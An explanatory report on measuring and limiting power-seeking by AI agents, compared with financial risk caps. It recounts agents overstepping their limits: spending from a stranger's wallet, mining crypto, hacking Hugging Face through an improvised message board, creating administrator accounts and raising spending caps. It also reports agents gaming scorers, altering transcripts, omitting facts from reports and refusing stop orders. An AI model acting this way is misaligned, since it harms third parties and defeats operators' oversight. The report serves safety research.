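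How to interpret an empowerment score depends on its purpose. In the study, Qwen did badly on the mock Reddit site but had high empowerment, because in about 40% of its runs it left the test environment, mostly for the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat this as an inflated estimate of ability, but the high score would be a useful warning for an operator who wanted to know when an agent had left its permitted area.

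This version has a worse defect as a training cost. By definition, an agent that always takes the same action scores zero, because an observer learns nothing new from seeing that action. An agent trained to keep its score low could therefore avoid any penalty by logging in as administrator at every opportunity. Song and colleagues gave their agents varied goals and didn't train them on the score, and they warn that optimising for empowerment can encourage gaming.

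### Power in text games

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues released in 2023, relies on people to label power. It contains 134 text games, with more than 572,000 scenes in total, in which a player chooses among listed actions. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* that the benchmark defines power as the ability to influence the state of the world and adds up four kinds over a playthrough: physical energy in watts, money, effects on well-being and social influence. The reference labels combine experts' judgements, and crowdworkers also labelled scenes. The four kinds count equally in the sum, though the games don't establish how much social standing a given amount of money is worth.

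Mujtaba and colleagues reran ten of the games. A player that chose at random defines 100 on the scale for power.

| Agent | Game points | Power | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 164 | 162 |
| Trained with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Points and classifiers weighted equally | 15.6 | 96 | 100 |
| Classifiers alone choose | 11.9 | 88 | 95 |

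Training for points alone raised power and harm by more than 60%. The artificial conscience is a model that predicts whether an action is harmful or power-seeking and lowers the value of such actions during training, so it works much like a penalty on estimated power. It removed about nine-tenths of the extra power, with a loss of 7% of the points. This is the best evidence in the literature on these measures that such a penalty can work. Reducing power below the random player's level meant losing roughly half the points or more.

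Language-model agents also took part, but they used LLaMA 2 7B, a small, old model that scored barely more points than the random player. Their low power scores are therefore weak evidence about capable agents.

Unlike a company network, the games list every possible action on a menu and have human-labelled scenes from which a classifier can learn. But the classifiers that Mujtaba and colleagues trained on such labels missed about one positive case in ten on average. The labels also ignore context. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) points out that betrayal may be the more ethical option in some scenes, and an agent whose job is to earn money would be penalised for choosing it.

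### Taking more than the task needs

In newer tests, the designers decide what a task requires and count what the agent takes beyond that, instead of measuring power as a whole. This is closer to what an operator wants to know.

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models administer a Linux machine across a total of 2,800 tasks. An agent seeking power might, for example, be asked to secure remote logins and also add its own key for later use. A language model checked every task for power-seeking and flagged 51, and people agreed with 40 of these. After correction, rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though some of Gemini's cases came from confusion about which task it was on. Power-seeking was nearly nine times as common in tasks that took 16 to 20 turns as in those that took five or fewer.

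These low rates depend on how the researchers defined their categories. Their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination, yet they counted refusals to obey a stop order separately. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 60 to 70%, usually because they doubted that the order was genuine. The researchers also instructed the judge to allow unneeded administrator commands that were standard practice. Azarm and colleagues acknowledge this second choice as a limitation and suggest that a future version could count such commands to give an upper bound.

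Agents use high-privilege tools unnecessarily more often when low-privilege tools fail. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models in 544 simulated scenarios, each with three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any of which could do the task. The low-privilege tools returned temporary errors such as failed connections. Six models used a high-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed under 10%. GPT-5.2 started with a high-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one after trying one low-privilege tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35.

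Agents also go beyond the task in work that looks successful. Across 201 office tasks, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that reached their goal. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) found that all ten agents it tested collected data outside the task's scope, at rates from 7% to 52%. The agents that completed more tasks tended to collect more of this data, so a crude penalty for gathering information might affect the most useful agents most.

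### A price or an alarm?

| Measure | Where it can be computed | What the number depends on | How an agent could keep it low | Effect on useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP penalty | Simulators in which the agent can learn every auxiliary value | Auxiliary goals, the meaning of "do nothing", λ | Effects that a one-step comparison misses | Charges for helpful changes; can stop the agent |
| Empowerment (EELMA) | Recorded runs on websites and with tools | How actions are encoded, how varied the runs are | Acting predictably; influence through people | Charges for a permitted login |
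| MACHIAVELLI power score | Labelled games, or wherever a classifier is reliable | The labels and the weight of each kind of power | Gains that the classifier misses | Charges for money and influence that the task requires |
| Excess over a task's minimum | Tasks whose minimum somebody has worked out | The definition of the minimum | Harmful use of permitted tools; excess that passes as standard practice | Little, if the minimum is right |

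None of these estimates of power is ready to replace a cap. Each depends on a prediction or a judgement that an agent could learn to exploit, whereas a spending limit uses a sum that the agent can't change. The excess tests come closest to what operators need, but they score finished runs on tasks that researchers prepared.

The measures are more useful as supplements to hard limits, because their errors then do less harm. If EELMA flags a login that turns out to be routine, someone spends a minute checking it, whereas a training penalty with the same error would teach the agent to avoid logging in. A developer could also use an AUP-style penalty in a simulator before release and keep the hard limits after it.

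Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, came close to showing current agents a cost for power. They reran Yang and colleagues' scenarios on eight models, with each tool's privilege class and cost written into its description. Unnecessary use of high privilege fell by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half, while irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. They call showing privilege a cheap complement to enforcement. Enforcement would also have been simple in these scenarios, because the low-privilege tools were enough for every task and an operator could have removed the others.

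## What have AI agents done with limits on money, compute and access in place?

Designers can easily remove an unneeded tool from a simulation because they listed every tool in it, but real systems contain routes that nobody has listed. In several cases that companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026, agents working under limits on money, computing power or access found and used such routes.

### A stranger's wallet

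On 26 June 2026, OpenAI was training an internal model from its GPT-5.6 Sol family on a programming task. The model had to update a cryptocurrency trading prototype and deploy smart contracts on Sepolia, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain. Deployment requires a fee, paid in test tokens with no market value. OpenAI "supplied no funded wallet" and gave the model no permission to spend from accounts it found by itself, according to the incident report quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*.

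The model looked for existing contracts and free test tokens but got neither. It then searched for accounts whose keys were already public, checked 362 addresses and paid the fees from one that held enough. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the model's recorded reasoning, which includes the question of whether this was ethical and the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned". The model's final message described the finished work but omitted the source of the money.

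The model had no money of its own and no permission to spend, but no system enforced either limit. A meter on the model's own spending would have shown zero because somebody else paid. The test network recorded the payment, but as a valid transaction signed with the correct key. OpenAI discovered the episode on 25 September, 91 days later, after expanding its monitoring. It has since restricted internet access in such cases and set up alerts for any model that gets a live connection. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI redacted the amount spent and that nobody has identified the wallet's owner.

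The incident caused almost no financial harm. OpenAI concludes that a model can substitute its own judgement about harm for the owner's permission, and the quoted reasoning supports this. It is less clear how plainly the model broke an instruction. "Gave no permission" could mean that the task never mentioned other people's accounts, whereas The Block writes that the model was not allowed to use them. The model did follow other restrictions. Qazinform's *OpenAI agent used someone else's crypto wallet to deploy contracts* notes that it limited the application's order button to the two functions the task permitted. Engadget writes that the agent hid what it had done, but none of the reasoning that these outlets quote is about concealment. The omission harms an operator who relies on the final report just as much if the model didn't intend it.

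AI agents have also raised enforced caps on real money. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to pay invoices in *I-HITL*, a study from Cornell Tech and Yale. Nine raised their own spending cap at least once, while the tenth stopped at the cap and reported the unpaid bills.

### Mining during training

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report, describes a case in which an agent diverted computing power. The agent, ROME, is an open-source model that a team at Alibaba trained to write software and use other tools. During reinforcement learning, ROME ran code in sandboxes, closed environments with restricted network access, on machines whose graphics processors the team had set aside for training.

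Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged security violations coming from the training servers. The traffic included attempts to reach the internal network and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining, in which a computer earns coins by doing calculations for a blockchain. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent, ROME, was running code. ROME had used some of the processors for mining and, in another instance, had opened a remote-access connection to a machine outside the company's systems. It had not been prompted to do either, and its tasks did not require them.

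The training metrics showed no sign of the mining, and a total of processor-hours probably would not have either. The firewall detected the mining because it checks where traffic goes. If ROME had diverted the processors to something that sent no unusual traffic, the team might not have noticed.

The account gives no dates or amounts, so it is unclear how long the mining went on before the first alert or how many processors it used. It also doesn't identify who would have received the coins or report any reasons that the agent gave. The team calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect of training an agent to use tools, but it is hard to see how mining would help to repair a program. The published evidence doesn't rule out that the agent wanted money for later, or that it was trying out commands and had learned about mining scripts from public code. The team responded by building training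 tasks with tempting unsafe shortcuts, such as changing protected system files to finish a coding job, and showing the model safe solutions.

In another case, the agent's reason for seeking extra computing resources is easier to guess. IT Brief UK reports that an OpenAI model found a resource missing, then tried to log in to other running machines in its owner's part of the system. It also probed machines elsewhere, without success. OpenAI later replayed this and similar cases to test new controls, which caught far more of the unwanted actions than before.

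### Seven hundred agents attack one company

The largest case concerned access. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software vulnerability. OpenAI ran each agent in a separate sandbox without direct internet access. It left out the safeguards in customers' versions to measure the most the models could do. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal package service.

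In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. They found that agents had turned the package service into a message board. About 1,200 agents used it between 8 and 13 July to send one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

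The agents started with login details they found exposed on the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, they then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They took less than 13 hours to get from a single process to administrator-level access in several parts of the system.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice what its agents were doing.

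| Date in 2026 | What came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet, during training | In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents still did not grasp the board's significance |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a test in which agents were using the package service as a message board | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test |
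| 5 July | After heavy use brought the package service down, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it | OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew of and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and, on 20 July, linked its agents to the intrusion that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July |

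OpenAI thus made the connection 12 days after the July message board began and 23 days after the first alert in the table. In June, responders traced an alert to the right test but let the test continue. In the terms Chin and colleagues use for control, OpenAI failed more at deciding than at sensing.

Some of the access outlasted the agents that had gained it. During the clean-up, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test on 19 July in which another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential for itself. A single agent's record can't contain this kind of strategic harm, because one agent gained the access and another used it.

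### What were the agents after?

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents wanted to pass the test, but conclude that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret string as proof that it had broken into the target. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, writes that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours, but spent days looking for a way to make it appear legitimate because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the string. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the agents could have passed by simply submitting the string.

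The investigators explain the motive more convincingly than OpenAI does. The agents already had the strings, and many were confident that nobody could do their task in the intended way, so a stolen solution would have helped them little.

They had good reason for that confidence. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

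### Could a limit on each agent have revealed the attack?

OpenAI's agents ran separately, so an operator would naturally set a limit for each one. Judging by the averages, these limits probably wouldn't have revealed much. The 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages over roughly five days, which is about 58 per agent, or 12 a day. At Hugging Face, the defenders counted 17,600 actions, or about 25 for each of the 700 agents in the attack. The most active agents did far more than these averages, and a cap on messages might have caught them. For most agents, though, a cap low enough to restrict them would also have interrupted ordinary work.

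Checking permission scopes would have revealed even less. An agent could post messages using only its permission to install packages, which OpenAI had given every agent for good reason. An administrator who checked one agent's permissions would have found nothing wrong, yet those same permissions let 1,200 agents coordinate.

At OpenAI, some agents also took advantage of others that had little budget left. Wijk and colleagues describe "recruiters" that looked for such agents and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks. The results went on the message board for the others. Jarne Ornia and colleagues' theory predicts that an agent near the end of its budget will tend to gamble because it has little left to lose. A separate budget for each agent can therefore make some agents easier to sacrifice, and it does not remove the results they leave for the rest.

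Individual budgets still had some effect. OpenAI gave its agents different allowances for reasoning, and agents with larger allowances were more likely to join the message board. Tighter allowances would probably have reduced participation, but would also have measured the models' abilities less completely. Ending runs also helped. Many agents stopped around the start of 12 July, including all the attack's central coordinators that the investigators had identified. The investigators don't know why the agents stopped. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, although the investigators think the lack of useful results also contributed.

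A total across all agents was more informative. The package service failed on 4 July under the combined load, and this failure led responders to the administrator access. The combined load could have been unusual even if no single agent's use of the service was. An operator who counted all messages, new accounts and network connections from a test together would have had a better chance of noticing the group's activity, though someone would still have had to interpret the counts correctly.

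Another weakness of individual agents' transcripts is that the agents tried to alter them. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' sample showed clear interest in doing so, and in about 7% of the transcripts an agent had successfully disguised a command or its output. These alterations were small tests, and the preparations for them remained visible. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues report altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and they can't rule out that they missed larger changes. The two statements may refer to different logs, but an investigator shouldn't treat one agent's transcript as a complete record.

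### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

These cases came to light one by one, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents cross a limit. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test, or about 8% of runs. With a sample of this size, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 14%, and that range assumes the runs were alike, although they involved models from two companies.

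OpenAI describes the conditions in its account of tests by outside organisations. The agents played cybersecurity experts who had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a final piece of data. Their instructions named the networks they could attack and several systems they had to leave alone. The Institute gave them live internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and disabled the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, and models from another laboratory took the other 17.

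The 8% rate is for agents told to break into things, with open internet access and no cyber filters. A company whose agent processes invoices should expect a lower rate, but this test isn't enough to calculate how much lower. The test's instructions were unusually clear about what was off limits, so vague orders can't explain all of the 19 actions.

After the incident with the Hugging Face agents, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this tendency fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial products. OpenAI has an interest in this result, and outsiders have not yet confirmed it, but it suggests that the July figures are a poor guide to how those products behave.

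Companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language programming forum, in activity dating back to mid-May. The public learned of this from outside researchers and a news report. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the incident was "similar to the ones we'd shared". A count of disclosed incidents would therefore be too low, and would especially miss repeated kinds of incident, which matter most for estimating a rate. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was writing a new, voluntary framework for reporting such incidents.

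### Finishing the task or seeking power?

The agents that gave themselves administrator accounts to pass a test were seeking power, if judged only by their conduct. They may or may not have had a drive for power beyond the test, and this affects what an operator should expect once the task is easy or finished.

In most of the cases, the agents acted as they did in order to finish the task. The model in the wallet case tried permitted sources first and took the money when they failed, and the published accounts describe no further use of the wallet. The large majority of the Hugging Face agents were working on tasks that no model had solved, and their recorded reasoning was about the scorer. In an early Fortune report (2026), the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh said he saw no sign of scheming or attempts to mislead users. The later discovery that agents had tampered with transcripts complicates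 this view, but in the cases Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer and not people.

Task completion doesn't explain all of this behaviour. ROME's mining contributed nothing to its tasks. At OpenAI, some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help others, which looks more like group loyalty than either explanation. Wijk and colleagues report that agents joined the attack although they recognised it was unethical and out of scope, partly from a general inclination to help their peers. That recognition fits Thorstad's argument that models have a good grasp of moral scruples, but it did not stop these agents from acting.

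Some agents may also exceed their limits simply because they lose track of them. In an article on models that work for long periods, OpenAI says its models got worse at remembering instructions as a run went on, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer.

The two main explanations can also be combined. OpenAI reviewed the training of the research model behind most of the intrusion and found that the model had sometimes earned reward by probing and exploiting its surroundings. Such probing became more common during one training run. If taking extra access earns reward in enough tasks, training can make it a habit, which may then appear in tasks where the access is useless. The agent would then seek power in practice, even though its developers had rewarded it only for finishing tasks. The theory of instrumental convergence predicts similar behavior, but as the result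 of a plan rather than a learned habit.

Experiments could separate these possibilities better than incidents do:

- **Make the task solvable.** An agent that only wants to finish should stop taking extra access when the permitted route works. The high share of unsolved tasks on the message board points this way, but impossible tasks also keep agents running for longer, so a fair test would compare runs of equal length.
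- **Declare the task finished and leave the agent running.** An agent that only wanted to finish has no reason to gain more access, or to hide or defend what it has. One that wants power does.
- **Make lasting access the more expensive route.** If an agent creates a permanent account when a quicker method would complete the job, the task alone doesn't explain its choice.
- **Change the task and keep the opportunity.** If an agent takes the same access when it is repairing software, writing a report and booking travel, a habit or a general drive becomes more likely than a need specific to one job.

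*Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* suggests telling the model that researchers are watching closely and checking whether it misbehaves less. Less misbehavior would be evidence that the model knows its actions are unwanted, but it might not reveal the motive, since an agent bent on finishing its task and one bent on gaining power might both behave better under observation. The proposal also includes a simulated hospital, where the model must keep bed occupancy at a set level, to find out how far it would go to claim success. This would measure how dangerous the drive to complete a task can be on its own, which operators need to know whatever the motive.

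Tests of what agents do are becoming more important because an agent's stated reasoning may not remain a reliable guide. Almost everything investigators know about motive in the wallet and Hugging Face cases comes from reading that reasoning. Fortune reported in September that OpenAI had found a substantial decline in how much the recorded reasoning of its newer model, Astra, can reveal about potential misbehaviour.

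## What happened when financial firms and traders were capped?

Regulators can't observe a trader's intentions, so financial rules have long relied on limits that apply regardless of intent. People often have good reason to exceed or evade these limits: a trader may earn a bigger bonus from a larger position, and a smuggler may avoid arrest by keeping a deposit unreported. Investigators can demand emails and trading records afterwards, so the failures are unusually well documented. The record overrepresents failures, though, because limits that work seldom lead to inquiries.

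### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. It covers brokers and dealers with direct access to the stock exchanges, who had to comply by November 2011. Their controls must be designed to block orders before they reach the market if they would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold, or if they look like mistakes, for example because they are duplicates or far too large. The firm must also review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

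On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, which accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost control of the program that sent its orders to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, describes how this happened:

1. The program, a router, split each customer's order into smaller ones. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter used to stop Power Peg once it had filled the customer's order, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and didn't retest the function.
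2. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's servers. A technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg.
3. On 1 August, orders with that flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. With no working counter, it kept sending orders long after it had filled the originals.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions. Averaged over the 45 minutes, Knight made about 1,500 trades, took on $2.5 million of new positions and lost $170,000 every second.

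Knight did have limits, but none of them could stop the router.

| Control | What Knight had | Why the orders continued |
|---|---|---|
| Price limit | Orders could be priced at most 9.5% away from the best price in the market | It didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 |
| Position limit | $2 million on the "33 Account", which collected trades that matched no customer order | Exceeding it didn't block anything |
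| Firm-wide capital threshold | None that could block orders | The router had no total to check |
| Monitoring | PMON, a tool that displayed positions after each trade | It sent no alerts and didn't show the limits, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy |
| Check on the router's output | None | Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it |

If the $2 million limit had blocked further orders, the positions would have reached it in less than a second at their average pace. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, which would have meant a loss of about $140,000 at that limit. Such a tight limit might have interrupted ordinary business, but the positions would have reached even a firm-wide limit of $100 million in about 41 seconds, with a loss of roughly $7 million. These estimates assume that the positions grew evenly and that no orders were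 already on their way to the exchanges. Knight's actual position limits did not count outstanding orders, so even a working block could have let the total exceed the limit.

A position limit nearly meets the bounding condition for a buyer, who can lose no more than the price paid. It is weaker for a short seller, because a share's price can rise without limit. A working limit would also have protected other traders that morning. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by over 10%, so some traders bought or sold at prices distorted by Knight's faulty program.

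Knight's staff received warnings but had no plan for responding to them. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled", but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. Once trading began, senior staff noticed the growing positions and tried to fix the fault while the router was still running. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

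Knight had also reviewed its controls after the rule took effect. Staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, one trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices based on leftover test data. Knight fixed that desk's system without asking whether others could make similar errors. It had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, so the missing block was technically possible. In March 2012, its chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule.

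### The London Whale and a smaller number

A firm-wide block on orders wouldn't help much if the firm could change how it measured its positions. JPMorgan did this in January 2012 with value at risk (VaR), a standard estimate of how much a portfolio could lose. The 95% one-day VaR is the smallest amount x for which the chance of losing more than x in a day is at most 5%. If L is the day's loss,

VaR₉₅ = min {x : P(L > x) ≤ 0.05}.

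A portfolio with a VaR of $100 million should therefore lose more than $100 million on no more than about one trading day in 20. Like a rule that an agent may overspend in at most 5% of its runs, a VaR limit does not limit the size of the worst losses. For example, a portfolio might gain $1 million on 97 days out of 100 and lose $500 million on the other three. It would lose about $14 million a day on average, but its 95% VaR would be below zero because losses occur on only 3% of days.

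A value-at-risk (VaR) limit can encourage positions that risk rare but large losses. Suleyman Basak and Alexander Shapiro showed in 2001 that, in their model, an investor under a VaR limit often chooses more exposure to risky assets than an investor without one, and loses more when things go badly. The limit gives the investor a reason to avoid moderate losses and accept larger ones in the rare cases that VaR doesn't measure.

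At JPMorgan, the risky portfolio belonged to the Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits. Its London traders held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. One trader's positions were so large that other traders nicknamed him the London Whale. In January 2012, the office's growing risk pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk (VaR) limit of $125 million for four days in a row, and the bank temporarily raised the limit to $140 million. On 30 January, it adopted a new VaR model for the office, which lowered the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million and ended the breach without the bank having to sell any positions. The VaR figures come from *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

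The portfolio's net size, measured by the face value of the contracts, rose from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion by the end of March. The bank dropped the new model in May, and the portfolio's losses eventually reached at least $6.2 billion.

Part of the fall in VaR came from an arithmetic error. JPMorgan's inquiry, published in January 2013, found that a spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates when it should have divided by their average. If a rate rises from 2% to 3%, the correct result is 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%, but the spreadsheet would give 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the error halved every such change and made the market look less volatile than it was.

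This error can be dangerous even if nobody planned it, because an office that is over its limit has good reason to welcome a lower risk estimate and little reason to check it for mistakes. When the estimate halves overnight while the positions stay the same, the drop reflects a change in the model rather than in the risk.

JPMorgan's limits also worked more like alarms than caps. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, which summarises the Senate report, quotes the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, as saying that a breach was meant to lead to "a conversation about the situation", not an automatic freeze. Even these conversations seem to have been rare, as the subcommittee found few emails, messages or calls in which anyone asked whether the trading strategy made sense as VaR rose. An automatic freeze could have stopped the portfolio's growth in mid-January, but it would have done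 much less after 30 January because it would have relied on the lower VaR figure.

### Nine thousand dollars at a time

The US rules on cash show a simpler way to keep a recorded number low. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, according to *31 U.S. Code § 5324*, a guide by the law firm Federal Criminal Defense Advocates. This is a reporting threshold, not a cap, so a customer can still deposit $45,000. But someone who wants to avoid a report could instead make five deposits of $9,000.

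To deposit an amount A in cash without triggering a report, a customer needs A ÷ $10,000 deposits, rounded up. Each extra deposit takes perhaps half an hour, while a report could start a tax or drug investigation, so splitting is often worthwhile for anyone with something to hide. Lowering the threshold to $1,000 would make splitting ten times as much work, but banks would then have to report a vast number of ordinary transactions. Banks must also add together the cash transactions they know one person made in a day, but the customer can use several banks or wait until the next day.

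Congress therefore made the splitting itself an offence in 1986. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* bars anyone from structuring a transaction, or helping or trying to do so, "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another federal law or the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months. Making each transaction smaller doesn't reduce that 12-month total, but spreading the transactions over a longer period can.

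The law had to mention purpose because the deposits can look innocent. A café that takes in $9,000 of cash a week and banks it every Friday makes the same deposits as a drug dealer who is dividing up a larger sum. A ban on repeated deposits just under $10,000 would catch the café too. Checking each transaction separately would miss the dealer. Prosecutors therefore have to look at other evidence, such as whether the person had the whole sum at the start, asked about the threshold or visited five branches in one afternoon.

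Purpose can still be difficult to define. Waldemar Ratzlaf went to a casino in Reno with $100,000 in cash to pay towards a gambling debt. The casino told him it would have to report the payment and lent him a limousine and an employee to visit nearby banks, where he bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each. In 1994, the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the law then required proof that he knew splitting the cash was illegal, not just that he wanted to avoid a report. Congress removed that requirement later that year, but prosecutors still have to prove that the defendant intended to avoid the report.

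### High prices without an agreement

A purpose test is much less useful when several firms cause harm together without intending to, as can happen when they let software set their prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* calls this autonomous algorithmic collusion, in which algorithms reach prices above the competitive level although nobody designed them to collude.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They simulated two firms selling similar products, each with a unit cost of $1. In every round, both firms set their prices simultaneously, and customers bought from one of them or from neither. Each firm used Q-learning, in which a program tries out actions and updates its estimate of the long-term profit from each one. The programs had access to the previous round's prices but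 couldn't send messages.

The table gives two benchmarks for this market under the experiment's standard settings. At the competitive price, neither firm can earn more in a single round by changing its price while the other firm's stays the same. The monopoly price maximizes the two firms' combined profit. The table also shows the most profitable one-round price cut against a rival charging the monopoly price. Profits are per potential customer.

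| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $0.223 | $0.223 |
| $1.92 | $1.92 | $0.337 | $0.337 |
| $1.66 | $1.92 | $0.412 | $0.201 |

If firm A cuts its price from the monopoly level to $1.66, it earns 7.5 cents more in that round. But if firm B responds by charging the competitive price from then on, A earns 11.4 cents less in every later round, so the cut has cost A money by the end of the second round. Two programs that learn that price cuts lead to such retaliation can therefore keep prices high without exchanging messages.

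Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from the competitive level (0%) to the monopoly level (100%), and the programs typically reached 70% to 90%. At 85%, each firm in the table would earn about $0.320, or 44% more than under competition. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

Critics doubted that firms would use Q-learning programs, because they needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn and competitors could exploit them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) repeated the experiment with language models, which don't need this training. After each round, each of the two agents saw all prices and its own sales, but neither was given the formula for demand. Their instructions, written in everyday language, were to maximise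 long-term profit, with no mention of collusion, retaliation or the fact that the competitor was a computer. The paper's original experiments used GPT-4 and lasted 300 rounds.

The agents quickly reached prices and profits well above the competitive level. One version of the instructions repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both versions led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to the monopoly level, which in the table is 51% above the competitive level. A manager could easily choose the first version without suspecting that the choice would matter. Fish and colleagues found similar results when they made demand uneven between the firms, let the firms use different algorithms or replaced the older model with GPT-5.2.

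The researchers also tested why the agents kept prices high. They returned a simulation to an earlier round and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage from another run about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had without the change. This is good evidence that worry about price wars in the written reasoning affects the price, though it doesn't explain how the models acquired this tendency.

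Trading programs can produce a similar result. Fish and colleagues cite work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which speculators using Q-learning sustained higher profits than competition would allow. These are simulations too, and real markets have more firms, new competitors and customers who complain. They also cite a study that found faster growth in markups at firms that had adopted AI pricing. That fits the concern, but those firms may differ from others in ways that also raise their markups.

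Limits on each firm wouldn't prevent this harm. A spending limit wouldn't stop a firm from raising its price, because that costs nothing, and a loss limit wouldn't apply because both firms are making money. A limit on the size of each price change would only slow the rise. With a 9.5% limit like the one on Knight's orders, a firm could go from $1.47 to $1.92 in three steps. A maximum price of $1.50 would work, but the regulator would have to know that the competitive price was $1.47, and nobody knows that figure in a real market. The harm is visible only when the market's prices are compared with competitive prices.

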